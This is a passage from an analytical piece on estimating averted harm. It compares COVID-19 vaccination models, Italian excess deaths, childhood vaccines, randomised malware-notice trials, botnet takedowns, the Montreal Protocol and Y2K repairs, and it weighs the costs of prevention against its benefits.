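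Any government would probably have acted before deaths rose that far, and many people would have stayed at home without being told to. The assumption therefore probably makes the estimate of averted deaths too high, especially in countries that reopened quickly. The researchers chose it because they saw no reliable way to predict how governments, the public and the virus would have responded.

In *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* (2022), He, Ali and colleagues tested how much this matters. They built a transmission model for 12 countries and estimated that vaccines had averted up to 1.8 million deaths by mid-November 2021. They then lowered transmission in the run without vaccines by 10, 15, 20 and 50 percent from April 2021. They concluded that the overestimate of deaths averted was generally minimal unless transmission would have fallen by more than 25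 percent.

The equation from the town example helps explain this. If each case would infect three others, an unchecked epidemic eventually infects 94 percent of people. Cutting transmission by 25 percent lowers that share only to 85 percent, but cutting it by half lowers it to 58 percent. The effect also depends on how fast the virus was already spreading. If each case would infect two others, a 25 percent cut is enough to lower the share from 80 to 58 percent.

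A reduction of more than 25 percent is also quite plausible for a country facing a Delta wave without vaccines. If the reduction is large enough, He and colleagues' model gives a negative number of deaths averted, because the extra precautions would have saved more lives than the vaccines did. They therefore say that vaccines averted more than 1.5 million deaths "or at least precluded the need" for stricter measures.

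If people would otherwise have avoided some of those deaths by staying at home for another year, the vaccines spared them that year at home rather than averting those deaths. This is still a large benefit. An analyst can count either the deaths that would have followed reopening without vaccines or the harm of staying closed, but not both in full, because the two could not have happened together.

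The assumption can also understate the benefit of a vaccination campaign. New Zealand kept the virus out for most of 2021, so removing its vaccines from the model adds few deaths. But those vaccines let the country reopen after the study period ended with far fewer deaths than it would otherwise have had.

### The lower estimate

Ioannidis and colleagues used a static model to estimate how many deaths Covid-19 vaccination averted worldwide from its start to October 2024. They divided people by age, by whether they had caught the virus before their first dose and, for older people, by whether they lived in care homes. They also separated the period up to November 2021 from the later period, when the more contagious but less deadly Omicron variant took over.

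| Input | Up to November 2021 | Omicron period |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people who would have caught the virus without a vaccine | 20% (10% to 40%) | Everyone |
| Fatality rate, over 70 and living at home | 1.8% (1.3% to 2.3%) | One third as high |
| Fatality rate, over 70 and in a care home | 12% (10% to 25%) | One third as high |
| Vaccine effectiveness against death | 75% (40% to 85%) | 50% (30% to 70%) |

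They assumed a benefit one fifth as large for people who had already been infected. In total, they estimated that vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths, or one for every 5,400 doses, with 90 percent of those deaths averted among people aged 60 and over. By comparison, Watson and colleagues' version based on reported deaths implies one death averted for every 385 first or second doses in a single year.

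The published range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million comes from changing one input at a time. Changing two at a time widens it to 1.0 million to 6.0 million, and Ioannidis and colleagues say the full uncertainty is wider still. This is a range of scenarios with no probability attached, so it isn't directly comparable to a 95 percent interval.

The study also estimates 14.8 million years of life saved, or about six years per death averted. This estimate assumes that people who would have died of COVID-19 had half the life expectancy of others their age, because many were already ill. Care home residents account for 12 percent of the deaths averted but only 2 percent of the years of life saved.

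### Where the two estimates differ

Comparing 2.5 million with 14.4 million understates the disagreement, because the smaller figure covers almost four years and the larger covers one year. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccination averted about 1.1 million deaths up to November 2021. The transmission model's estimate for nearly the same period is 13 times as high.

EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* reproduces an interview with Infectious Disease Special Edition in which Ioannidis said that researchers in 2021 had overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, paid too little attention to how quickly it waned, and used less credible fatality rates. Because a static model multiplies its inputs, we can calculate how much changing each one would narrow the gap between the estimates.

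| Input | Value in the static model | Extreme value | Effect on deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people who would have caught the virus | 20% | 100% | × 5.0 |
| Vaccine effectiveness against death | 75% | 100% | × 1.3 |
| Fatality rates | Middle estimates | Top of the published range | × 1.5 |
| Protection of other people | None | 21% of all deaths averted | × 1.3 |

Together, the four changes multiply the estimate by about 13, to 14.2 million, which is slightly below the transmission model's figure.

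Vaccine effectiveness and waning can explain little of the gap, since even a perfect vaccine would avert only a third more deaths than one that is 75 percent effective. Indirect protection has a similarly small effect.

The share of people infected is the input that can vary the most. Ioannidis and colleagues chose 20 percent, a figure they call very uncertain, partly because the average vaccinated person had at most about half a year in which to catch the virus before Omicron. A transmission model instead calculates the share, which rises steeply when Delta reaches a population that has reopened without vaccines. Much of the disagreement is therefore again about the behaviour assumption. The share should be low if the analyst expects that people would have stayed careful without vaccines, but it will be high if the model keeps transmission at its actual level.

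Fatality rates affect the estimates more than they appear to in the table. If everyone on Earth had caught the original virus once without a vaccine, about 14.8 million people would have died at the middle fatality rates that Ioannidis and colleagues used. Watson and colleagues estimate that 18.1 million people would have died in a single year without vaccines, or 31.4 million in the version based on excess deaths. The static model could not produce either figure at those rates, even if it assumed that everyone was infected.

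Whether the fatality rates are accurate depends on how many people COVID-19 killed. About 44 percent of the world's population had been infected by November 2021, according to the estimate that Ioannidis and colleagues used. At their fatality rates, those infections would have caused about 6.5 million deaths if they were spread evenly across ages and vaccines had saved nobody. This is close to the 5.5 million deaths in the model fitted to official reports, but far below the 18 million in the version fitted to excess deaths. The excess death figures therefore suggest that these fatality rates are too low. Ioannidis and his co-authors consider global estimates of excess deaths extremely uncertain and did not use them.

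Using world averages may also lower the static estimate. That estimate assumes that 46 percent of people in every age group over 30 got a vaccine before their first infection, but rich countries with many very old people vaccinated far more of their populations than poor countries did.

For example, two hypothetical countries each have 100,000 people over 70. One vaccinates 90 percent of them, and 3 percent would have died without a vaccine. The other vaccinates 10 percent, and 1 percent would have died. Without vaccination, 2,800 of the vaccinated people in the two countries would have died. Using the averages of 50 percent and 2 percent gives only 2,000. Trying higher and lower averages would not reveal this error, because it comes from using averages.

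### Ranges that do not overlap

The top of the static model's range is 4.0 million deaths averted over four years, far below the bottom of the transmission model's range, 13.7 million in one year. Even with every input set to its most favourable published value, the static model gives no more than about 5 million by November 2021. At least one of the ranges must be wrong, because vaccines can't have averted fewer deaths in four years than in the first of those years unless they caused a huge number of deaths later, which neither team suggests.

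This uncertainty about whether a model has the right form is called structural uncertainty. Reported intervals usually leave it out because researchers calculate them by varying the numbers inside one model. The narrow interval around 14.4 million shows how precisely the model can be fitted to the data, but the estimate could still be far from the true number.

Researchers who use the same general kind of model can also reach different estimates. He et al. estimate that vaccination averted at most about 670,000 deaths in India and six other countries combined. Watson et al. estimate 3.9 million in the World Health Organization's South-East Asia region, which includes India. Both estimates are based on reported deaths.

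Estimates vary even for the United States, which has good records. A study by He and colleagues estimated that vaccination averted about 686,000 deaths there between January and mid-November 2021. Scimex's *In less than a year, COVID-19 vaccines may have saved 235,000 lives* reports a figure about a third as high for a similar period. Both teams concluded that vaccines had prevented about 60 percent of the deaths expected without vaccination, so their estimates differ mainly because they expected different numbers of deaths.

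The truth probably lies between the two global estimates. The higher one assumes the world would have reopened without vaccines, which is hard to believe. The lower one, 2.5 million, is hard to reconcile with two regional studies that Ioannidis and colleagues cite. One found 1.6 million deaths averted in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and the other found 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Together these exceed the lower estimate for the whole world, even though they leave out the United States, China and India. The regional studies could also be too high, but they make 2.5 million look more like a cautious estimate than a central one.

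Even 1.0 million deaths averted, the lowest total that Ioannidis and colleagues reached by varying two inputs at once, is a very large benefit. We can therefore conclude that vaccination saved many lives without settling the disagreement, but we need to settle it to know how many lives a faster campaign would have saved. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccinating at least 40 percent of the eligible population in every country by the end of 2021 would have averted another 599,300 deaths, but this estimate depends on every assumption behind the 19.8 million.

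### Objections to both estimates

Some critics reject this kind of modelling altogether. Heneghan and Jefferson, in *Did Covid vaccines really save 12 million lives?*, object that the higher estimate relied on an assumed 88 percent protection against infection after two doses of an mRNA vaccine. They argue that models should not be used to establish whether a treatment works. UnHerd (2025) made a similar objection to both global estimates, that the researchers assumed vaccines saved lives and then calculated how many.

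They are right that neither study can show that vaccines work. If effectiveness were set to zero, both models would give an estimate of no deaths averted. But the models combine data on infections and deaths with separate evidence of effectiveness. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* cites randomised trials and an analysis of 50 studies, which found mRNA vaccines 84 to 86 percent effective at preventing hospital admission among adults, with lower protection later. The academy's president cites both global studies for the statement that the vaccines saved "millions of lives", which is the strongest claim the two studies jointly support.

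The objection to the 88 percent figure is stronger, because protection against infection faded within months. A model that keeps this protection too high will overstate how much vaccines slowed the virus. But only about a fifth of the deaths averted came from reduced transmission, so correcting this alone would still leave an estimate of many millions.

Watson and Barnsley still use the earlier model and its range of 14 million to 20 million deaths averted, rather than the lower figure, in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026). They repeat the assumption that behaviour and restrictions would have stayed the same, and acknowledge that the paper leaves out the costs and benefits of lifting lockdowns.

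Vaccine researchers have also raised few objections to the lower estimate, partly because its conclusions about who benefits are familiar. In the article that EATG reproduced, Paul Offit, who directs a vaccine education centre in Philadelphia, said that the study found nothing new about which groups are at risk. The first version of the study left out deaths from vaccine side effects. Ioannidis and colleagues added an estimate of these deaths in a December 2024 revision, and their figure for deaths averted stayed at 2.5 million.

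Researchers don't have to assume a vaccine's effectiveness if they have death records by vaccination status. Lin, Demirhan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns*, had such records for people over 50 in New South Wales. They applied the weekly death rate among unvaccinated people to everyone in that age group, correcting for waning immunity and for people who would already have been infected. They estimated that there would have been 21,250 deaths without vaccines between August 2021 and July 2022, compared with the 3,495 that occurred.

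This approach assumes that unvaccinated people resemble everyone else, rather than assuming how effective the vaccine is. By 2022 unvaccinated people made up less than 5 percent of the age group, and they may be sicker or less careful than average, which would make the estimate too high. But they lived among vaccinated people, who were less likely to infect them, so their death rate was probably lower than it would have been with no vaccines. Lin and colleagues warn that, for this kind of reason, the basic method can greatly underestimate the deaths averted.

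### Italy's deaths from all causes

Corrao, Porcu and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating All-Cause Deaths Averted in the First Two Years*, started from total deaths in the Italian regions of Lombardy, Marche and Sicily. Counting all deaths avoids having to decide which ones to attribute to COVID-19. It also includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were too full to treat them.

The researchers fitted a time series model to daily deaths from 2015 to 2019, accounting for the long-term trend, season and temperature. They used it to predict how many people would have died between December 2020 and October 2022 without the pandemic. Actual deaths exceeded the prediction by 40,036.

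This resembles the interrupted time series used for booter takedowns, but with an important difference. The time series measures the harm the pandemic did despite the vaccines. It doesn't measure the effect of the vaccines, so the researchers needed another step:

deaths averted = excess deaths observed × (1 / (1 − prevented fraction) − 1)

The prevented fraction is the share of excess deaths that vaccination averted. Corrao and colleagues calculated it from how many people had received each dose and from published estimates of effectiveness, which they varied by dose, time since vaccination and variant. It came to 61.7 percent overall. The 40,036 deaths that occurred were therefore 38.3 percent of the deaths that would have occurred without vaccines. This gives 104,513 deaths without vaccines, of which 64,477 were averted.

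The result is sensitive to that fraction. The same 40,036 deaths would imply about 40,000 averted at 50 percent and about 120,000 at 75 percent. A small error matters more when the fraction is higher, because the observed deaths are then a smaller share of the total the analyst is estimating.

The formula also treats every excess death as one that vaccines could have prevented at the same rate. A heatwave that the model failed to predict would add to the observed deaths and increase the estimate of deaths averted. If heat caused 1,000 of the excess deaths, the estimate would include about 1,600 averted deaths that had nothing to do with COVID-19.

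The estimate of deaths averted by vaccination can be lower where better health care also prevents deaths, as may have happened in Lombardy. The region gave more doses per person than Marche or Sicily and had the highest prevented fraction, 65 percent. But its estimated rate of deaths averted was the lowest, at 22 per 10,000 people a year, compared with 36 in Marche and 32 in Sicily. The formula multiplies deaths above the predicted number, and Lombardy had fewer of these, perhaps because its health service coped better.

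Scaling the study's results up to all of Italy gives about 239,000 deaths averted. That is more than 9 percent of Ioannidis and colleagues' global total, though Italy has less than 1 percent of the world's population. The comparison is another reason to think the global total is too low, even though Italy's share should be high because its population is much older and more thoroughly vaccinated than most, and the Italian figure includes deaths from other causes.

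### Fifty years of childhood vaccination

Routine childhood vaccination has probably averted far more deaths than COVID-19 vaccination. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccines against 14 diseases saved 154 million lives between June 1974 and May 2024, including those of 101 million infants. Each death averted added 58 years of life on average, about ten times the figure in the lower COVID-19 estimate, because most of the people saved were young children.

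Measles vaccination accounts for 93.7 million of the estimated 154 million deaths averted, or 61 percent, so the total depends heavily on one disease. If measles vaccination had averted half as many deaths as estimated, the total would fall to about 107 million. Errors in the estimates for rarer diseases would barely change the total.

The counterfactual is also harder to estimate over fifty years. Children in most countries were better fed in 2024 than in 1974 and had better access to hospitals, so a child who caught measles was more likely to survive. An analyst who applied the fatality rates of the 1970s to the whole period would credit vaccines with lives that food and medicine would have saved anyway. But vaccines also kept hospitals from filling up with measles patients, which may be part of why care improved.

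The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a network of research groups, addresses structural uncertainty by having several groups model the same disease. Each group runs its own model with and without vaccination, and the consortium combines the results. All the groups use the same population data and vaccination coverage, so differences between their results must come from the models and the other inputs each group chose.

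Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues (2021), in *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*, used this approach to estimate that vaccination would save 97 million lives between 2000 and 2030, with an interval of 80 million to 120 million. Relative to its central estimate, that interval is more than twice as wide as the one around Watson and colleagues' 14.4 million. Almost half of the 97 million is a forecast for 2020 onwards that assumes a world without COVID-19.

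A similar exercise for COVID-19, with both teams using the same fatality rates and the same assumption about behaviour, would show how much the choice between a static and a transmission model matters. Even if the two estimates agreed, they could both be wrong, because models that share an input also share its errors. For example, if a government reports vaccinating 90 percent of its children when the true figure is 60 percent, every group in the consortium will overestimate the lives saved there.

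## Checks that show whether an estimate can be trusted

Estimates of averted ransoms and of averted deaths can go wrong in the same ways, so a reviewer can ask the same questions about both. The most useful first questions are about how the analysts designed the comparison, because more data can't fix a badly designed comparison.

1. Before the action, did the analysts write down the counterfactual and how long they expected the effect to last?
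2. Is there an untreated comparison, such as a country, a group of victims or a set of computers that the action did not reach?
3. Does the method find an effect where none should exist? An analyst can run the same calculation on 50 dates when police did nothing. If ten of them show a fall as large as the one after the takedown, the fall is weak evidence. Comparing the booter seizures with the previous Christmas was a small version of this test.
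4. Do independent data agree? Two estimates that share an input count as one on that point.
5. Do we know from other evidence how the action prevents harm?
6. Who produced the number, and can others rerun the calculation?

A good estimate does not have to pass every check. A randomised trial can show an effect that nobody can explain, because its comparison is so strong. An estimate with no comparison has to rely on a well-understood mechanism.

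### Randomised trials of malware notices

Criminals often hack ordinary websites and use them to spread malware. Security companies and volunteers email the owners and their hosting companies, who are usually free to ignore the message. Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* that nobody had systematically assessed how well such reports work. But they described several experiments, which are the best evidence on any intervention against botnets or malware.

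Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, took two months of reports that the public had sent to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation, and randomly assigned the reported websites to three groups. They sent a detailed notice with evidence of the infection for one group, a minimal notice for another, and nothing for the third. Random assignment should make careful owners and stubborn infections about equally common in each group, so a large difference in cleanup is probably due to the notices.

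| Time since the notice | Clean, detailed notice | Clean, no notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 13% | 19 points |
| 16 days | 62% | 45% | 17 points |

About 45 of the 62 cleanups per 100 websites would have happened without the notices, so the notices caused 17, or 27 percent of the total. That percentage is the "share due to this intervention", which analysts of takedowns usually have to guess. Without the third group, the researchers might have credited the notices with all 62 cleanups.

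The trial also gives a rough measure of the exposure averted. If the gap stayed between 17 and 19 percentage points from day 1 to day 16, sending 100 detailed notices prevented about 270 website-days of infection.

The minimal notices worked about as well as sending nothing. They served as a kind of placebo, because those owners and hosting companies also received an email. The result suggests that recipients of the detailed notice acted because of the evidence in it, so anyone who sends these reports could improve them with little effort by including such evidence.

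Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, ran a similar trial on websites infected by the Asprox botnet to test whether recipients would respond better to a well-known sender. Before starting, they calculated that 80 websites per group would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.84 days in average cleanup time. They then used a random number generator to assign each website to a control group or to one of three senders: an individual with a Gmail address, a Dutch university or StopBadware.

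In the second and larger wave of the trial, 26 percent of the control group was clean after 16 days, compared with 44 to 49 percent of the websites whose owners received notices. This gain of 18 to 23 points is close to the 17 points that Vasek and Moore found three years earlier with a different source of infected websites. The first wave showed a larger gain, with 35 percent of the control group clean compared with 65 to 80 percent of the notified group. But that control group contained only 17 websites, six of which were clean, so the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 15 to 60 percent.

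The sender made no significant difference. But the second wave had only about 60 websites per sender, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for one sender.

Even a randomized trial can measure its outcome incorrectly. Asprox showed false error messages to repeat visitors, so an infected website could look clean. Cetin and colleagues visited through fresh internet addresses and counted a website as clean only after three days without signs of malware, followed by a manual check. Any remaining errors would barely affect the comparison between groups if they were equally common in all of them, but they could still make the cleanup rates too high or too low.

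Another experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues describe included false reports about harmless websites. Three of the 22 hosting companies suspended the account or warned the customer anyway. An analyst who counted suspensions as successes would therefore include some that averted no harm.

Much larger studies can be less convincing if they lack random assignment. Li, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Remedying Web Hijacking*, followed 760,935 incidents and found that contacting website owners directly made cleanup over 50 percent more likely. In Vasek and Moore's trial, the increase was 38 percent (from 45 percent to 62 percent). Differences between the notices may explain the gap, but Google could contact only owners who had signed up for its alerts, and those owners are probably quicker to fix their websites anyway.

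Simple before-and-after counts give the most impressive figures. After one campaign to warn owners whose servers criminals could misuse for DDoS attacks, the number of vulnerable servers fell 92 percent in under three months, from 1.6 million to 126,000. That figure includes every owner who would have updated the software without a warning. In an experiment on Heartbleed, a widely publicised flaw in encryption software, notices raised the rate of repair by 47 percent. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues noted that the vast majority of systems stayed vulnerable in the first large studies of such warnings. They ran an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why.

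These trials measure website cleanup, not the harm it averts. A criminal who loses one website may hack another, and the value of each cleaned website is as hard to estimate here as it was for Gootloader.

### Why a whole takedown is hard to randomise

Researchers can leave some hacked websites in a control group because an owner can clean one site without affecting the others. The computers in a botnet usually depend on the same servers, so seizing the servers affects them all. Police could try to cut off a random half of the computers, but the operator would notice and could use the other half to rebuild.

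There are too few botnets for a trial that randomly assigns whole botnets to be taken down or left alone. Suppose 20 percent of botnets disappear within a year without any police action, and a takedown raises this to 40 percent. A trial would need about 80 botnets in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Georgoulias and colleagues found 28 notable takedowns in 14 years. At that rate, 80 takedowns would take 40 years, and by the end criminals would be using quite different methods.

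Even with enough botnets, takedowns would also affect the control group. Customers of a dismantled botnet might move to one the police had left alone, so the difference between the groups would include displaced harm. Police would also have to leave a dangerous network running if it was randomly assigned to the control group, possibly after years of investigation and with suspects about to flee.

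Smaller parts of an operation are easier to randomise. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* reports a trial with 177 customers of an internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai-family malware. The provider moved some customers to a quarantined part of the network, emailed others, and gave the rest no immediate notice. After a sinkholing operation, defenders could do something similar with the victims they discover. They often can't contact everyone on the first day, so they could contact hospitals and other urgent cases first and the rest in random order, which would give them a comparison group with little extra effort.

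Before a raid, police could also record which dataset they will use, how many attacks they expect each week without the takedown, and how long they expect the effect to last. An outside body could hold this forecast under seal until after the arrests, so it would not endanger the operation. The forecast could still be wrong, but police could not adjust it after seeing the results.

### The ozone layer without a treaty

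Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. No trial could test the treaty because there is only one atmosphere, and so no untreated comparison. The case for it depends on chemistry that scientists established separately from any attempt to evaluate the treaty.

Researchers first proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere later confirmed it. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used this knowledge to simulate a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. Their model calculated how the chemicals would destroy ozone and how the loss would change temperatures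 and winds, which in turn affect ozone.

The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. The summer radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes by 2060.

Modeling a known mechanism can reveal harm that does not show up in past data. An ozone loss of 17 percent in 40 years, continued in a straight line, comes to 36 percent by 2065, about half the model's figure. The difference is even larger in the tropical lower stratosphere, where simulated ozone stays constant until about 2053 and falls almost to zero by 2058. An analyst working only from the earlier trend would have predicted no loss there.

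However, the mechanism covers only part of the counterfactual. We can predict from chemistry what a given amount of CFCs would do to the ozone layer, but not how much industry would have produced. Production in 2065 would be almost four times the 2020 level at 3 percent annual growth, but only about one and a half times at 1 percent. The simulation also assumes that governments would not have restricted CFCs even as sunburn became far more common over decades. The vaccine models have the same problem, since they differ mainly in their assumptions about how people would have behaved without vaccines.

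The estimate for 2020 is easier to trust than the one for 2065 because people would have had less time to change course. The tropical collapse also depends on a longer chain of events, in which air rises faster over the tropics, the region cools, and the cooling sets off the same reactions that produce the ozone hole over Antarctica. Scientists have observed those reactions there, which makes the prediction much more credible than the model alone would.

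The journal published the referees' reports on *What would have happened to the ozone layer* together with Newman's replies, so outsiders could examine the reasoning. This is a weaker safeguard than having another team run its own model, but most takedown figures have had less scrutiny.

For botnets, only one step of the mechanism is well understood. A computer that can't reach its operator can't receive orders, and defenders can confirm that by watching the sinkhole. The next step depends on what the operator and the customers decide to do, which can't be predicted the way a chemical reaction can.

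### The dispute over the Year 2000 repairs

Some countries and companies prepared much less than others for the year 2000, so it should have been possible to compare them. The ozone treaty allowed no such comparison. The two sides still disagree about what the year 2000 comparison means.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug, as much as $500 billion worldwide, was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year, and the US and Australian governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from some places. In January 2000, neither those countries nor the small businesses and schools that had made no repairs suffered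 serious failures.

This is strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because officials had published them in advance, but weaker evidence that the repairs were useless. Defenders of the spending have several replies to the claim that they were.

One explanation for why countries that prepared less for Y2K did not have more trouble is that they depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that people in developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts the argument about computers for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. If anything, less advanced countries should have had more trouble, because they relied more on old software.

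A better reply is that late starters benefited from other people's work. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that experts expected the cost of repairs to rise above $4 per line of code by 1998, but it fell to a few pennies because programmers had built tools to automate the work. Suppliers had also corrected products they sold worldwide. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait and benefit in the same way. That is a fair question for a small country, but not every country could have followed Italy's example, because somebody had to pay for the tools first.

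*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, argues that outsiders underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations set their clocks back, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. This account implies that the threat was real enough to need a response, but also that a cheap response was often sufficient, at least for a while.

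The committee also points out that failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the international coordinating centre's website, even though reliable news services had described some in those countries. Governments could have hidden minor faults this way, but they could hardly have hidden a national blackout.

Italy also spent money on repairs, so it was not really an untreated country. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 Italy spent $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela, using the number of lines as a rough measure of how much technology a country uses. On those figures, Italy spent half as much as the United States and suffered no more, which is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had done nothing. But the figures cover only one year, and the Americans had started much earlier. The committee's estimate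 of $100 billion for all US spending comes to about $580 per line. If Italy spent nearly all its money in 1999, the United States spent about six times as much per line, which makes Quiggin's comparison more persuasive. However, late repairs were cheaper, so each dollar Italy spent probably bought more of them, which weakens the comparison.

Engineers could also observe part of the counterfactual directly by setting a computer's clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear plant did this in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried it at a car factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and that 4 percent of those, or about three, had a fault. That is too few to suggest general collapse but enough to stop a production line.

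Tests like these could have produced a good estimate if analysts had combined the results with the cost of each failure. They also showed before the deadline that some forecasts were much too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into other equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, when organisations had already spent much of the money, testing had reduced the forecast to 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

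Quiggin made another forecast from events in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur that year, as computers began handling dates after 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system failed in 1999, Quiggin put the best estimate for 2000 at zero, even without further repairs. That is a little too confident, because seeing no failures in 1999 is statistically compatible with an expected number of up to three that year, and so with about six in 2000. The lack of failures in 1999 was also partly due to repairs that organisations had already made.

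The central disagreement is about what would have happened after a system failed. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, except in critical systems that had to run continuously. Over 70 percent of companies in US surveys had experienced Year 2000 faults before the rollover, and the public had noticed almost none of them. This suggests many faults were easy to fix.

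But that approach works only if somebody notices the fault. From January 2000, software used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

Quiggin accepts that the Y2K repairs prevented some problems and that critical systems needed attention, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. They disagree about how much of the spending was worthwhile, and no estimate of averted harm exists that could settle the question. A survey in early 2000 could have compared hours lost at similar companies with and without repairs. Slate found in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had investigated whether the money was well spent. In *Y2K*, written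 25 years after the event, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

The best-known assessments also came from people with a stake in the answer. Thomas had led Deloitte's international Year 2000 services. The Senate committee had spent almost two years urging organisations to act before judging that the effort was justified. Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. These stakes don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to want data that others could check.

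### What each case supports

The table sorts the cases by the strongest claim their evidence supports. The weakest claim is that the intervention averted some harm. A stronger one gives the order of magnitude, meaning the plausible estimates lie within about a factor of ten of one another. The strongest gives a usable number, which is precise enough to compare the intervention with others or with its cost.

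| Case | Strongest supported claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notices about hacked websites | Usable number, for websites cleaned | Two randomised trials found similar gains from detailed notices |
| Hive decryption keys | Order of magnitude, for ransoms | The FBI knew whom it had helped, but its $130 million counts demands that many victims would not have paid |
| Montreal Protocol | Order of magnitude, for ozone loss | The chemistry is well established, but future CFC production is an assumption |
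| COVID-19 vaccination | Order of magnitude, for deaths | Trials show that the vaccines work, and regional studies make the lowest global totals implausible |
| Childhood vaccination | Order of magnitude, for deaths | The vaccines' effects are well known, but food and health care also improved over fifty years |
| Emotet takedown | Some harm averted | The botnet was offline for almost ten months, but the loss rate and the displaced share are guesses |
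| Avalanche takedown | Some harm averted | Sinkholes kept infected machines away from criminals, but nobody knows what the criminals would have done with them |
| Qakbot takedown | Some harm averted, probably | The criminals' own records give a good run rate, but nobody measured how many customers switched to other tools |
| Booter seizures, December 2022 | Some harm averted, probably | Attacks fell in all four datasets, but the holidays may explain much of the fall |
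| Year 2000 repairs | Some harm averted | Tests found serious faults, but nobody properly compared organisations that made repairs with those that did not |

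## Setting averted harm against the cost of prevention

An intervention can avert harm and still not be worth its cost. The most visible cost is the operation's budget, which should include the value of the other cases the investigators could have worked on. *Behind the Botnet*, a study of Avalanche using German police data, argues that takedowns are so difficult and costly that researchers should explore other ways to disrupt botnets.

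An intervention can harm people who were not its target, which is called collateral cost. Offenders may also retaliate, as when attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after Dutch police led the Webstresser takedown. Revenge attacks belong on the cost side only if the estimate of averted harm leaves them out, for example because it covers only the harm done by the dismantled service.

### Legitimate websites on Avalanche's list

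Most of the domain names that the authorities blocked in the Avalanche operation were unregistered, and blocking those cost almost nothing. But some of the names that the malware generated already belonged to legitimate websites. The Nymaim malware family generated short names such as "arbres", the French word for trees, and the Matsnu family joined English words into names such as "researchmadness".

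In the 2017 round, 3,719 of the roughly 850,000 names were already registered. Security organisations were using 1,177 of those as sinkholes, and prosecutors had to classify the other 2,542. They judged 1,397 (55 percent) to be legitimate, compared with 1,014 of 1,416 (72 percent) in 2018. Seizing every registered name would therefore have affected more innocent owners than criminals.

Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020) built a model to reduce this manual work, described in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*. The model used 36 features drawn from existing records, such as a domain's age and whether the Internet Archive had saved pages from it. The researchers couldn't look for malware activity, because the criminals would not use most of the names until later, and they avoided visiting the websites, since that might have alerted the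 criminals. The most useful features concerned time, because criminals tend to register a domain shortly before they need it, while legitimate owners often keep one for years.

The researchers trained the model on the prosecutors' 2017 decisions and tested it on those from 2018. It did much worse on the 2018 domains than on the 2017 ones, so they brought back investigators. In the combined method, investigators classify a random 15 percent of the new domains by hand to give the model examples of any new patterns. They then check the domains for which the model's classification is least certain.

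| Method | Legitimate domains marked for seizure | Malicious domains missed | Manual work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.4% (about 126) | 23.9% (about 96) | 100% |
| Model and investigators | 2.3% (about 23) | 2.6% (about 10) | 66% |

The combined method was 97.6 percent accurate. In the 2019 round it saved 76.9 percent of the manual work, but Le Pochat and colleagues gave no error rate for that year because the model had influenced the decisions they would have tested it against. The 2018 error rates measure disagreement with the prosecutors, who classified thousands of domains and may have made mistakes.

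A single accuracy figure gives equal weight to two kinds of error that harm different people. If police seize a legitimate domain, its owner loses a website and may struggle for a long time to get it back, whereas if they miss a malicious one, the harm falls on people whose computers are still infected. Since the criminals need only one working domain, the ten missed domains could do far more damage than the 23 wrongful seizures.

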